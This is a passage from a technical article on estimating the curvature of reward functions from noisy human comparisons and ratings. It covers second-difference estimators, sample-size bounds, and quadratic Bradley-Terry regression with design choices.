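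With enough different gaps, such judgements reveal more than the sign of the curvature. For example, a person could adjust the length of an answer until its quality seems exactly halfway between that of a 200-word answer and a 400-word answer. In the running example, this happens at 259 words, whereas a linear reward would put it at 300 (own calculation). The additivity argument from the unknown-link case also applies here. If two reward functions order all gaps alike and the gaps form a continuum, one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Error-free judgements of gaps therefore identify the whole Hessian up to a positive factor, including the part along the gradient that error-free comparisons of single answers miss. However, raters have to hold three or four answers in mind at once, which is easy for lengths or shades of grey but harder for essays.

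The kind of feedback needed depends on which aspect of the curvature is being measured. Ordinary comparisons are enough to recover trade-offs between features and the relative sharpness of a peak. Measuring diminishing returns away from the peak requires either a trustworthy noise model or asking raters how much better one option is than another. To measure how reward curves across prompts, raters must judge responses on the same scale for every prompt. The table assumes unlimited data, a twice-differentiable reward and raters who fit the stated model.

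| Feedback | Identifiable curvature | What stays open | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons | Bending of level surfaces; at a peak, the whole Hessian up to a positive factor | Second derivative along the gradient | The peak is rounded like a parabola |
| Error-free comparisons with an additive or quadratic reward | Whole Hessian up to a positive factor | Size | The assumed form is right |
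| Noisy comparisons, known link | Whole Hessian in units of noise | Bending in prompt features alone; single steps, if raters see only whole trajectories | The link is right |
| Noisy comparisons, unknown link | Whole Hessian up to a positive factor | Size, and the same gaps as with a known link | All pairs share one link, and gaps of many sizes occur |
| Noisy comparisons, noise that varies freely between pairs | As for error-free comparisons | As for error-free comparisons | The better answer wins more often |
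| Ratings on an even scale | Whole Hessian in scale units, including prompt features | Nothing beyond the unit | The scale is a straight-line function of reward |
| Ratings on a scale with an unknown bend | As for error-free comparisons | As for error-free comparisons | All raters share the bend |
| Choices between gambles | Whole Hessian up to a positive factor | Size | People maximise expected reward |
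| Willingness to pay | Whole Hessian in units of money | Bending in prompt features alone, if each judgement concerns one prompt | Money has constant value and stated amounts are accurate |
| Comparisons of two gaps | Whole Hessian up to a positive factor | Size | People can judge differences in quality |

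## Measuring curvature at one point with nearby comparisons

With unlimited votes, noisy comparisons with a known link function determine the reward function's whole Hessian. But votes cost money, and the simplest way to see how many votes a curvature estimate needs is to measure one second derivative at one point, using three outcomes along a line.

### The second-difference estimator

Choose a point $x$ and a spacing $h$, and assume a Bradley-Terry link.

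1. Collect votes between $x+h$ and $x$, and an equal number between $x-h$ and $x$.
2. Compute the share of votes that $x+h$ won against $x$, and the share that $x-h$ won against $x$.
3. Turn each share $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. These estimate $r(x+h)-r(x)$ and $r(x-h)-r(x)$.
4. Add the two log-odds and divide by $h^2$.

A Taylor expansion shows why this works. The two differences are

$$r(x\pm h)-r(x) = \pm h\,r'(x) + \tfrac{h^2}{2}r''(x) \pm \tfrac{h^3}{6}r'''(x) + \tfrac{h^4}{24}r''''(x) + \dots$$

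When we add the differences $r(x+h)-r(x)$ and $r(x-h)-r(x)$, the slope and third-derivative terms cancel. Dividing the sum by $h^2$ gives $r''(x)$ plus an error of about $\tfrac{h^2}{12}r''''(x)$. The error is zero if $r$ is quadratic.

In the running example, at 400 words with a spacing of 100 words ($h=1$), the 300-word and 500-word answers each win 38% of their votes against the 400-word answer. Both log-odds are −0.5, so the curvature estimate is their sum, −1. At 200 words, the 300-word answer wins 82% of its votes against the 200-word answer, and the 100-word answer wins 8%. The log-odds are 1.5 and −2.5, so the estimate is again −1, even though the slope there is 2 (own calculation).

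The order in which raters see the answers should be random. Suppose the outer answer always comes first, and raters pick the first answer 52.5% of the time when the two are equally good. This bias adds 0.1 to both log-odds and therefore $0.2/h^2$ to the curvature estimate. At a spacing of 50 words, that is 0.8 of false curvature (own calculation).

Comparing $x+h$ with $x-h$ directly measures the slope, not the curvature, because subtracting the two expansions cancels the second derivative and leaves $2h\,r'(x) + \tfrac{h^3}{3}r'''(x)$. For a quadratic reward, the difference in reward between two lengths equals the difference in length times the slope at their midpoint. A comparison of 500 with 400 words therefore measures the slope at 450 words, and a comparison of 400 with 300 measures it at 350. The change between these two slopes gives the curvature. A comparison of 500 with 300 words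 gives only the slope at 400, so collecting more votes on that pair does not reveal the curvature.

With several features, the same steps give the second derivative along any direction in which the analyst can move the outcome. Mixed derivatives follow by subtraction. In the two-feature example, adding 100 words and one worked example together gives a second difference of $H_{11}+2H_{12}+H_{22}=-3$. Subtracting $H_{11}=-1$ for length and $H_{22}=-4$ for examples leaves $2H_{12}=2$, so the mixed derivative $H_{12}$ is 1. A Hessian in ten features needs 55 such directions. Measuring each one separately wastes votes, so the next section describes how to fit them all at once. The method also needs outcomes that differ only in the chosen direction, which is easy to arrange for machine settings but harder for essays.

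### How many comparisons one curvature needs

With $n$ votes on a pair, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about $1/(n\,p(1-p))$. At the peak of the running example, both pairs have the same $p$. Splitting $N$ comparisons equally between them gives the curvature estimate a variance of $4/(N\,p(1-p)\,h^4)$. For a standard error of 0.1 on a curvature of size 1, we therefore need

$$N = \frac{4}{p(1-p)\,h^4 \times 0.01}.$$

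The table shows the result for four spacings (own calculation).

| Spacing $h$ | Lengths compared with 400 words | Votes won by the 400-word answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 and 450 | 53% | 25,700 |
| 1 | 300 and 500 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 2.2 | 180 and 620 | 92% | 228 |
| 3 | 100 and 700 | 99% | 454 |

At close spacing, the votes split almost evenly. The difference in reward is $h^2/2$, so halving the spacing cuts it to a quarter and raises the required number of votes about sixteenfold. At wide spacing, nearly everyone prefers the 400-word answer, and the estimate depends on the few raters who disagree. With 454 comparisons at $h=3$, each pair produces only two or three dissenting votes on average. There is about a 16% chance that at least one pair produces none, which makes the log-odds infinite, so the formula gives no usable estimate (own calculation).

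In this example, a spacing of about 2.2 needs the fewest comparisons, and the middle answer then wins 92% of its votes. The same win rate is best at any quadratic peak. If the curvature is $\kappa$, the best spacing is about $2.2/\sqrt{\kappa}$, and a relative error of 10% takes about 228 comparisons whatever $\kappa$ is (own calculation). An analyst who doesn't know the curvature can run a small pilot and widen the spacing until the middle answer wins roughly nine votes in ten.

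Away from the peak, the slope makes one of the pairs lopsided before curvature has much effect. At 200 words, the best spacing is about 140 words, and the same precision takes about 2,800 comparisons, twelve times as many as at the peak. Finding the sign of the curvature takes far fewer comparisons than estimating its size. At the peak with $h=1$, about 150 comparisons put the estimate three standard errors below zero (own calculation).

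### Wide spacing and rewards that are not quadratic

The figure of 228 depends on the reward being exactly quadratic. Suppose the true reward is $-\ln\cosh(x-4)$. Its second derivative at 400 words is also −1, but its sides straighten out, and far from the peak the reward falls by about one unit for each further hundred words away. The second difference is then −0.96 at $h=0.5$, −0.87 at $h=1$ and −0.63 at $h=2.2$, even with unlimited votes. The spacing that needs the fewest votes for a quadratic reward, $h=2.2$, would therefore understate this curvature by more than a third.

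The best spacing balances this bias against the noise in the votes. For a total root-mean-square error of 0.1, it is about 70 words and requires about 14,000 comparisons, roughly sixty times the quadratic figure (own calculation). Much of the apparent efficiency in estimating curvature therefore comes from assuming the reward function's shape. Wide spacing also makes the estimate depend more on the link function, because careless votes and the exact form of the noise matter most when nearly all raters should agree. Raters who pay less attention to some answers than to others can create false curvature at any spacing, as a later section explains.

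A kink gives a different pattern. If raters penalise every word above or below a fixed target equally, so that $r(x)=-|x-4|$, the second difference at the target is $-2/h$, which is −2 at a spacing of 100 words and −4 at 50 words (own calculation). An estimate that keeps growing in magnitude as the spacing shrinks suggests a kink, where no second derivative exists.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

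People can also rate the three answers separately. Suppose each rating equals the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit. The best design gives half the ratings to the middle answer, which counts twice in the second difference, and a quarter to each outer answer. The variance of the curvature estimate is then $16/(Nh^4)$, so a standard error of 0.1 requires $1{,}600/h^4$ ratings. That is 25,600 at $h=0.5$ and 1,600 at $h=1$, almost the same as for comparisons (own calculation).

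In a close comparison, a number on a scale gives little more information than a choice between two answers, because the noise is much larger than the difference in reward and a finer reading mostly records noise. Even if raters reported the exact size of the noisy difference they perceived, and the analyst averaged their reports, close comparisons would need only about 18% fewer judgements than choices would (own calculation).

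At wide spacing, far fewer ratings than comparisons are needed because ratings don't saturate; 68 ratings suffice at $h=2.2$ and 20 at $h=3$. A rating also requires reading one answer rather than two. But the number of ratings needed grows with the square of their noise, so raters with a noise of two log-odds units would need to supply four times as many. Any bend in the rating scale also affects the measured curvature, though not its sign at a peak.

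### What smooth comparisons identify about the slope

The calculations so far concern one estimator. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) almost completely answers how well any estimator of the gradient could do. The paper minimises a cost function, so the account here reverses its signs to fit rewards.

They consider three models of a rater. An exact rater always picks the better outcome. A bounded-error rater is right with at least a fixed probability above one half, however close the two outcomes are, and a majority vote over repeated questions makes her nearly exact. A smooth rater prefers $y$ to $x$ with probability

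$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \Phi\big(r(y)-r(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is a smooth function with $\Phi(-t)=-\Phi(t)$ and a positive slope $\gamma$ at zero. Her votes approach coin flips as the outcomes approach each other. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both of this kind, and in log-odds units the Bradley-Terry model has $\gamma=\tfrac14$.

As before, exact comparisons show the direction of the gradient but not its length. When the votes come from a mixture of people or prompts, even the direction can be lost. In the paper's example, two types of judge are equally common. In one population, each step to the right is worth 3 units to the first type and −1 to the second. In another population, it is worth 1 and −3. The average reward therefore rises to the right in the first population and falls in the second, but exact comparisons look identical in both because the first type always votes for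 moving right and the second type always votes against it.

Smooth comparisons can distinguish these populations. Under Bradley-Terry, a move of a tenth of a step to the right wins about 52.5% of pooled votes in the first population and 47.5% in the second (own calculation). Such votes identify the comparison gradient, which is the gradient in $y$ of the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $x$, taken at $y=x$. Chen and colleagues prove that it equals $\gamma\nabla r(x)$ or, in a mixture whose members share the same $\gamma$, $\gamma$ times their average reward gradient. In the running example, the comparison gradient is 0.5 at 200 words, so ten extra words raise the probability of winning from 50% to about 55%. The factor $\gamma$ itself remains unknown, as does rater sensitivity.

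The same argument carries over to curvature. If we differentiate the probability twice in $y$ and then set $y=x$, the chain rule gives

$$\gamma H(x) + \Phi''(0)\,\nabla r\,\nabla r^\top .$$

The second term hides the curvature along the gradient when comparisons are error-free. Here $\Phi''(0)=0$ because $\Phi$ is an odd function, so the votes identify $\gamma H$ even if the link is unknown (own calculation). The unknown factor $\gamma$ multiplies both the slope and the curvature, so their ratio is identifiable too. An analyst who distrusts the logistic link can use small spacings and add up the amounts by which the two win rates differ from one half, without computing log-odds.

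### The cost of estimating the gradient

Chen and colleagues estimate the comparison gradient with random directions. The simplest version draws a random direction $u$ of length one, has a rater compare $x+hu$ with $x$, and records $C=1$ if $x+hu$ wins and $C=-1$ otherwise. It then averages the vectors

$$\frac{d}{2h}\,C\,u$$

over all comparisons. The expected value of $C$ is about $2\gamma h\,(\nabla r\cdot u)$, so directions that point uphill get positive weights and those that point downhill get negative ones. Averaging $u\,(\nabla r\cdot u)$ over all directions gives $\nabla r/d$, and the factor $d/(2h)$ restores the scale. The method doesn't require knowledge of $\Phi$ or $\gamma$.

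After $N$ comparisons, the variance is at most $d^2/(4h^2N)$. If the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the bias is of order $h$. If the Hessian is Lipschitz as well, the leading errors in opposite directions cancel and the bias falls to order $h^2$. To reach a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, the spacing $h$ must therefore shrink like $\varepsilon$ in the first case and like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the second. Keeping the variance below order $\varepsilon^2$ then takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons with a Lipschitz gradient and $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ with a Lipschitz Hessian.

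The paper also proves that no comparison-based method can improve on these orders, even if it knows the link function and chooses each pair based on earlier votes. The proof uses a family of rewards that are nearly linear close to $x$ and flatten out further away. Distant comparisons give little information about the slope at $x$ because the rewards there are almost the same, while nearby comparisons have small reward gaps, so their votes are close to coin flips. The proof bounds the information a single vote can carry about the slope, then divides the total information required by that bound to get the minimum number of votes. The matching bounds are strong evidence that the sample requirement comes from the votes themselves rather than the estimation method.

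The number of noisy ratings needed to estimate a gradient scales with $d$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the number of comparisons, which fits the calculation above for close pairs. No fixed number of comparisons is enough for arbitrarily steep rewards. $N$ votes can produce at most $2^N$ different records, so they can't distinguish among infinitely many possible slopes. Nearly all the votes also agree when the slope is very steep.

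For rewards with kinks, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient of a version of $r$ averaged over a small Gaussian neighbourhood of $x$, instead of the gradient of $r$ itself, by comparing pairs of points drawn near $x$. With a fixed averaging width, this takes of order $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ comparisons. The averaged reward has a curvature even at a corner, but as with the second difference, the size of that curvature depends on the chosen width.

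### The cost of estimating a second derivative

No one appears to have published a comparable bound for the Hessian. The nearest work is probably *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which fits a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model of an unknown function) to comparisons and uses its Hessian to choose the next search direction. According to the paper, whether this second-order information is reliable enough to be useful "is not obvious", and the paper's discussion of the question includes no sample bound.

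For a single direction, the argument that Chen and colleagues use for the gradient extends easily. The noise in the second difference has a variance of order $1/(Nh^4)$, compared with $1/(Nh^2)$ for a slope, because the signal is $h^2$ times the curvature instead of $h$ times the slope. If the Hessian is Lipschitz, the bias is of order $h$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires a spacing of order $\varepsilon$ and

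$$N \sim \frac{1}{h^4\varepsilon^2} \sim \varepsilon^{-6}.$$

If the third derivative is also Lipschitz, the bias is of order $h^2$, so the spacing can be of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $N$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ (own calculation).

A better estimator can't improve these orders. Two rewards can agree everywhere except within a distance $h$ of $x$ and still have second derivatives at $x$ that differ by $\varepsilon$. Within that distance, the rewards need not differ by more than about $\varepsilon h^2$. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the smallest possible $h$ is a multiple of $\varepsilon$, so the win probability of any pair differs between the two rewards by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^3$. Detecting a difference of that size in a proportion takes about $1/(\varepsilon^3)^2=\varepsilon^{-6}$ votes. With a Lipschitz third derivative, the smallest possible $h$ is a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$,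 so the probabilities differ by about $\varepsilon^2$ and detection takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ votes (own calculation). This argument covers only one direction and does not settle how the number of votes needed for the whole Hessian grows with the number of features.

If the Hessian is assumed to be Lipschitz and nothing more, halving the error of a slope takes eight times as many comparisons, and halving the error of a curvature takes 64 times as many. The straight-sided reward $-\ln\cosh(x-4)$ is smooth enough for the better rate, but cutting its total error from 0.1 to 0.05 still raises the requirement from about 14,000 comparisons to about 250,000 (own calculation). Few studies could collect that many comparisons to estimate one number at one point. With a realistic number of comparisons, an estimate has to rely on an assumed form for $r$ or on votes collected elsewhere in the feature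 space.

### Why exact comparisons are so much cheaper

When comparisons are exact, finding the direction of the gradient takes few of them. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, find it to accuracy $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, and prove that any method needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their method constructs $d-1$ directions that lie almost along the level surface, then takes the direction perpendicular to all of them. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions*, achieve the same upper bound by finding the feature with the largest slope, then using binary search to find the ratio of every other slope to it.

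Each answer from an exact rater can halve the remaining uncertainty, however close the two outcomes are. For ten features and an error of 0.01, $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ is about 70, while $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ is 100 million. These figures leave out constant factors, and the smaller one is for finding only a direction, but the gap is real and comes from the spacing between outcomes. To find a direction to within $\varepsilon$, we must compare outcomes so close together that curvature doesn't change the answer. If the gradient is Lipschitz, that means a spacing of order $\varepsilon$ and gaps in reward of order $\varepsilon^2$. A smooth rater's chance of being right then exceeds one half by only order $\varepsilon^2$, so it takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ repetitions to be confident of each answer (own calculation). Human raters approach the logarithmic result only when the outcomes are plainly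 different.

Exact comparisons also give part of the curvature at a logarithmic cost. Let $n$ be the unit vector along the gradient. We can estimate $n$ at $x$ and at $d$ points a short step away, one along each feature, and see how it turns. Its derivative is

$$\frac{(I-nn^\top)\,H}{|\nabla r|},$$

which contains precisely the second derivatives that error-free comparisons can identify relative to the slope, 54 of them when there are ten features. The total is of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, or roughly a thousand for ten features and an error of 0.01, again without constant factors (own calculation).

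Comparisons cannot determine the second derivative along the gradient, even with unlimited data. Because many functions with different curvature fit the same set of exact comparisons, Scheinberg and Xiong measure an algorithm's accuracy by distance in the feature space instead of by values of $r$.

An optimiser may not need the missing number. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) considers minimising functions with a single valley, which is equivalent to maximising rewards with a single hill. Its algorithm needs about as many exact comparisons as the best methods need exact function values, apart from logarithmic factors and over a middle range of accuracies. The algorithm combines gradient directions with searches along lines and planes, and never uses the gradient's length. Finding the best outcome can therefore require far less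 information than measuring how sharply reward falls away from it.

### Curvature near saddle points

Optimisers need some curvature information at a saddle, because the slope there is no longer enough to determine which way to climb. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and Li present an algorithm that escapes saddles using only exact comparisons. It needs about $d^{1.5}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where the slope is at most $\varepsilon$ and the function curves upwards by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in any direction. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for comparisons.

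Optimisers with access to gradients usually find the upward bend by computing $Hy$ for a trial direction $y$, subtracting the gradient at $x$ from the gradient at $x+sy$, where $s$ is a small step. Comparisons give only the directions of these gradients, so the subtraction is impossible without their relative lengths. Zhang and Li recover these lengths by estimating gradient directions at three points, $x-sy$, $x$ and $x+sy$. The gradient changes by nearly equal and opposite amounts on the two sides of $x$. Only one choice of relative lengths for the three gradients satisfies that condition, and it gives the direction of $Hy$. After repeating this to find a direction of strong upward bend, the algorithm tries a step each way along it and keeps the better point.

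The algorithm learns where the surface bends upwards but not by how much. The thresholds for slope and curvature are in units of reward, which can't be determined from comparisons, so the user has to provide bounds on how fast the gradient and the Hessian change. This agrees with the earlier finding that where the slope is zero, error-free comparisons identify the Hessian up to a positive factor.

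With noisy raters, the available guarantees are weaker. Chen and colleagues use their estimator to climb to a point where the comparison gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^5$ comparisons if the Hessian is Lipschitz. Such a point could be a peak or a saddle, since in both cases no small move wins much more than half the votes. Second differences can distinguish the two if they cover combinations of features. If the mixed derivative in the two-feature example were 3 instead of 1, reward would still fall whenever length or the number of worked examples changed alone. Changing both together would give a second difference of $-1+6-4=+1$, so the supposed best answer would be a saddle (own calculation).

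## Fitting a quadratic reward to comparisons

If the reward is quadratic throughout the region that raters see, every comparison in the region carries information about the same Hessian, so a single regression can estimate all its entries together. Otherwise, the fit returns a kind of average curvature over the region.

### The Hessian as regression coefficients

Write the reward as

$$r(x) = g\cdot x + \tfrac12\, x^\top H x ,$$

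where $g$ is the gradient at the origin. A constant would cancel from every comparison, so the formula omits it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ are

$$r(a)-r(b) = g\cdot(a-b) + \tfrac12\left(a^\top H a - b^\top H b\right).$$

The unknown entries of $g$ and $H$ each multiply a number that the analyst already knows, so the log-odds are linear in the unknowns. Ordinary logistic regression can therefore estimate them. With two features, the data row $z$ for one pair and the coefficients it multiplies are

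$$\big(a_1-b_1,\;\; a_2-b_2,\;\; \tfrac12(a_1^2-b_1^2),\;\; \tfrac12(a_2^2-b_2^2),\;\; a_1a_2-b_1b_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad (g_1,\,g_2,\,H_{11},\,H_{22},\,H_{12}).$$

In the example with length and worked examples, let $u$ be the length in hundreds of words minus 4, and let $v$ be the number of worked examples minus 1. The best answer is at $(0,0)$, and a 500-word answer with two worked examples is at $(1,1)$. The row for comparing the longer answer with the best one is $(1, 1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The true coefficients are $(0, 0, -1, -4, 1)$, so the log-odds are −1.5 and the longer answer gets 18% of votes (own calculation).

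The regression has no intercept, because swapping $a$ and $b$ must reverse the sign of the log-odds. Adding an intercept gives an estimate of the raters' bias towards whichever answer comes first. If all the eigenvalues of the fitted $H$ are negative, the estimated best outcome is at $-H^{-1}g$.

In industrial statistics, a response surface is an outcome expressed as a function of the settings that produce it. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, fitted such surfaces to subjective judgements and applied the method to food testing. His model makes the logarithm of each item's Bradley-Terry strength linear in the unknown parameters, so it can include squares and products of the explanatory variables. It also has a threshold below which a judge declares a tie. The published formulas for the standard errors contain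 mistakes, which van Berkum (1987) corrected in *Optimal paired comparison designs for factorial experiments*.

### How many comparisons the fit needs

A quadratic reward in $d$ features has $d$ slopes and $d(d+1)/2$ distinct second derivatives, for a total of $m = d + d(d+1)/2$ coefficients.

In logistic regression, a vote on a pair with win probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the information matrix, whose inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimates. When pairs are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about ¼ and the covariance matrix is about $4\left(\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\right)^{-1}$. The variance of the predicted log-odds, averaged over the $N$ pairs that raters compared, is then

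$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 4\, z_i^\top \Big(\sum_j z_j z_j^\top\Big)^{-1} z_i = \frac{4m}{N},$$

because the sum is the trace of an $m\times m$ identity matrix. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 means $4m/N = 0.01$, so the fit needs 400 comparisons per coefficient (own calculation).

| Features | Coefficients | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 65 | 26,000 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 530,000 |
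| 1,000 | 501,500 | 200 million |

An error of 0.1 in log-odds changes the predicted vote share of an evenly matched pair by 2.5 percentage points. If errors of this size are acceptable, a dataset as large as the leaderboard mentioned earlier, with 1.7 million comparisons, could support a full quadratic in about 90 features (own calculation). A language model's embedding usually has thousands of coordinates, so that is too little data to fit a full quadratic on a raw embedding.

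Lopsided pairs require more comparisons than the rule gives. If the better answer wins 80% of votes on every pair, the requirement rises to 625 comparisons per coefficient, and at 90% to about 1,100 (own calculation). The rule applies to predictions for pairs like those already compared. The error in any one entry of $H$ also depends on how far apart the pairs are.

Raters often rank several answers at once. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise results, and developers commonly feed these to the regression as if they were separate votes. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the regression still converges to the right coefficients when the rankings follow the standard extension of Bradley-Terry. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates in large samples.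 The pairs from one ranking are not independent, so an analyst should not count each of them towards the 400.

Error-free raters would again need to answer far fewer questions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, fit rewards that are linear in chosen features by asking questions that each cut the set of possible weights roughly in half. This takes on the order of $m\log\kappa$ questions, where $\kappa$ grows with the number of weights and the precision wanted. Their method doesn't carry over directly to a quadratic because it relies on constructing pairs with any chosen difference in features. With ten features, two outcomes have only 20 coordinates in total, while the row for a quadratic has 65 entries, so pairs of outcomes can't produce every possible row. A single wrong answer can also permanently exclude the true weights (own inference).

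### Coverage and the range of rewards

Zhu and colleagues also prove an error bound for any reward that is linear in known features, which includes a quadratic if squares and products count as features. Let $\theta$ be the vector of true coefficients, $\hat\theta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate within a ball of radius $B$, and $\Sigma$ the average of $zz^\top$ over the compared pairs. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

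$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}} .$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in predicted log-odds over the compared pairs, the same quantity as in the planning rule. The squared error again scales as $m/N$. Zhu and colleagues leave the constant $C$ unspecified, so the bound confirms how the required number of comparisons grows but can't be used to calculate that number.

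The bound depends on the range of rewards through $\gamma$. $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, so no reward can exceed $LB$ in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ for a pair whose log-odds are $LB$. It is ¼ when all rewards are nearly equal and about 0.018 when $LB=4$, and the bound requires 200 times as many comparisons in the second case (own calculation). This is a worst case, since few real pairs have log-odds that large. But squares grow quickly, so a quadratic reward does take extreme values at the edges of a wide region. Using a narrower region avoids them.

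The bound depends on coverage through $\Sigma$, so it limits errors only along combinations of features that raters have compared. Suppose 800 votes in the running example are spread equally over the three pairs of 100-, 200- and 300-word answers. The fitted quadratic predicts the log-odds on those pairs with a typical error of 0.2. For an 800-word answer against a 400-word one, where the true difference is −8, the standard error is 4.3 (own calculation). Even in the best case, where the true reward is quadratic, these votes leave it very uncertain how bad a very long answer is.

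An optimiser can exploit such errors. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons raters provide. They recommend choosing by a pessimistic reward, the lowest value consistent with the data. In the same case, the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. In general, the bound on this loss grows with a coverage factor, which measures how far the best policy's answers lie from the compared ones.

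When raters compare random pairs from a pool of answers, each answer appears in many pairs, so the rows are not independent draws. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this situation, with $d$ features and an error of $\varepsilon$, on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers in the pool and $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons per answer are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The result recovers the coefficients only up to scale and assumes Gaussian features. It does not cover a quadratic fit, because a feature and its square can't both be Gaussian. The planning rule takes the pairs as fixed and remains valid if votes are independent given the pairs, but it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the pool (own inference).

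### Assuming a simpler Hessian

Three common assumptions about the Hessian reduce the number of coefficients to fit, and therefore the number of comparisons needed. Assuming it is diagonal sets every mixed derivative to zero. Assuming it is sparse means that only a few entries are non-zero, though their positions are unknown. Assuming it is low-rank means that the reward curves along only a few directions.

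Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that if only $k$ of the $m$ coefficients are non-zero, the best achievable squared error in predicted log-odds falls from order $m/N$ to order $k\log(m/k)/N$. With 50 features and 100 non-zero coefficients, $k\log(m/k)$ is about 260, compared with 1,325 for the full fit, so the same error would need about a fifth as many comparisons if the constants were equal (own calculation). The constants are too loose to use for planning. In a standard case, the upper bound has a factor of about 1,300 where the planning rule has 4 (own calculation from the paper's figures).

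The estimator that attains this rate tries every set of $k$ coefficients, which is infeasible at this size. The practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. According to Yao and colleagues, its squared error is of order $k\log m/N$ when the matrix $\Sigma$ is well behaved, and of the larger order $\sqrt{k\log m/N}$ otherwise. They report that such methods predicted preferences better than the usual baselines on both synthetic and language-model data. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so the fit understates curvature. Refitting without the penalty, using only the selected columns and fresh votes, removes most of that bias.

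A sparse Hessian is a reasonable assumption when the features are named attributes and there is reason to expect that most of them don't interact. For instance, the best length of an answer may well depend on the number of worked examples but probably not on the font. The assumption is hard to defend for embeddings, because their axes are largely arbitrary and rotating them turns a sparse Hessian into a dense one.

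A diagonal Hessian is the more extreme assumption. It needs only $2d$ coefficients, or 20 for ten features, and it also depends on the choice of axes. An analyst can check it by adding product columns for the few pairs of features most likely to interact. In the two-feature example, a diagonal Hessian would miss that longer answers should have more examples. It would also put the ratio of sharpest to flattest curvature at 4 instead of 6.2, even if both diagonal entries were exactly right (own calculation).

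Low rank suits embeddings better because rotating or stretching the axes doesn't change the rank. A Hessian of rank $s$ has $sd - s(s-1)/2$ free numbers. With 50 features and rank 3, the total including slopes is 197 coefficients, or about 79,000 comparisons at 400 per coefficient (own calculation). The log-odds are not linear in the unknown directions, so this is not an ordinary logistic regression, but penalizing the sum of the Hessian's absolute eigenvalues keeps the fit convex. The fitted reward is exactly linear in every direction outside the Hessian's range. Unless the slope in those directions is also zero, the reward rises forever, so a low-rank fit needs explicit limits on the region where it applies.

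Another option is to project the embedding onto ten directions before fitting, which brings the number of coefficients back to 65. These are usually the directions in which the answers vary most, but the reward may not curve along them.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Since the information matrix depends on the rows, an analyst can choose pairs that make it large before collecting any votes. The most common criterion is D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the matrix. The volume of the joint confidence region for the coefficients is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so a D-optimal design makes this region as small as possible. Changing the units of a feature does not change which design is D-optimal.

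The weight $p(1-p)$ depends on the reward the analyst is trying to learn. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) therefore uses local D-optimality, meaning optimality for one assumed set of rewards. Analysts usually avoid the problem by choosing the design as if $p = 1/2$ for every comparison. The information matrix is then proportional to that of an ordinary linear regression on the same rows (Nyarko, 2019, *Optimal Paired Comparison Experiments for Second-Order Interactions*).

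The even-vote assumption can matter a lot. For one feature with three levels, an even-vote design gives each of the three pairs a third of the votes. But with the running example's answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, the condition that Kahle and colleagues derive gives half the votes to each neighbouring pair and none to 100 against 300, because the result of that comparison is almost certain. When the two neighbouring gaps are equal, the outer pair gets no votes once the better answer in each neighbouring pair wins about 74% of the time (own calculation). A small pilot study is enough to show which case applies.

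A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz makes it possible to check a design. If $M$ is the information matrix per comparison, the design is D-optimal exactly when

$$p(1-p)\; z^\top M^{-1} z \;\le\; m$$

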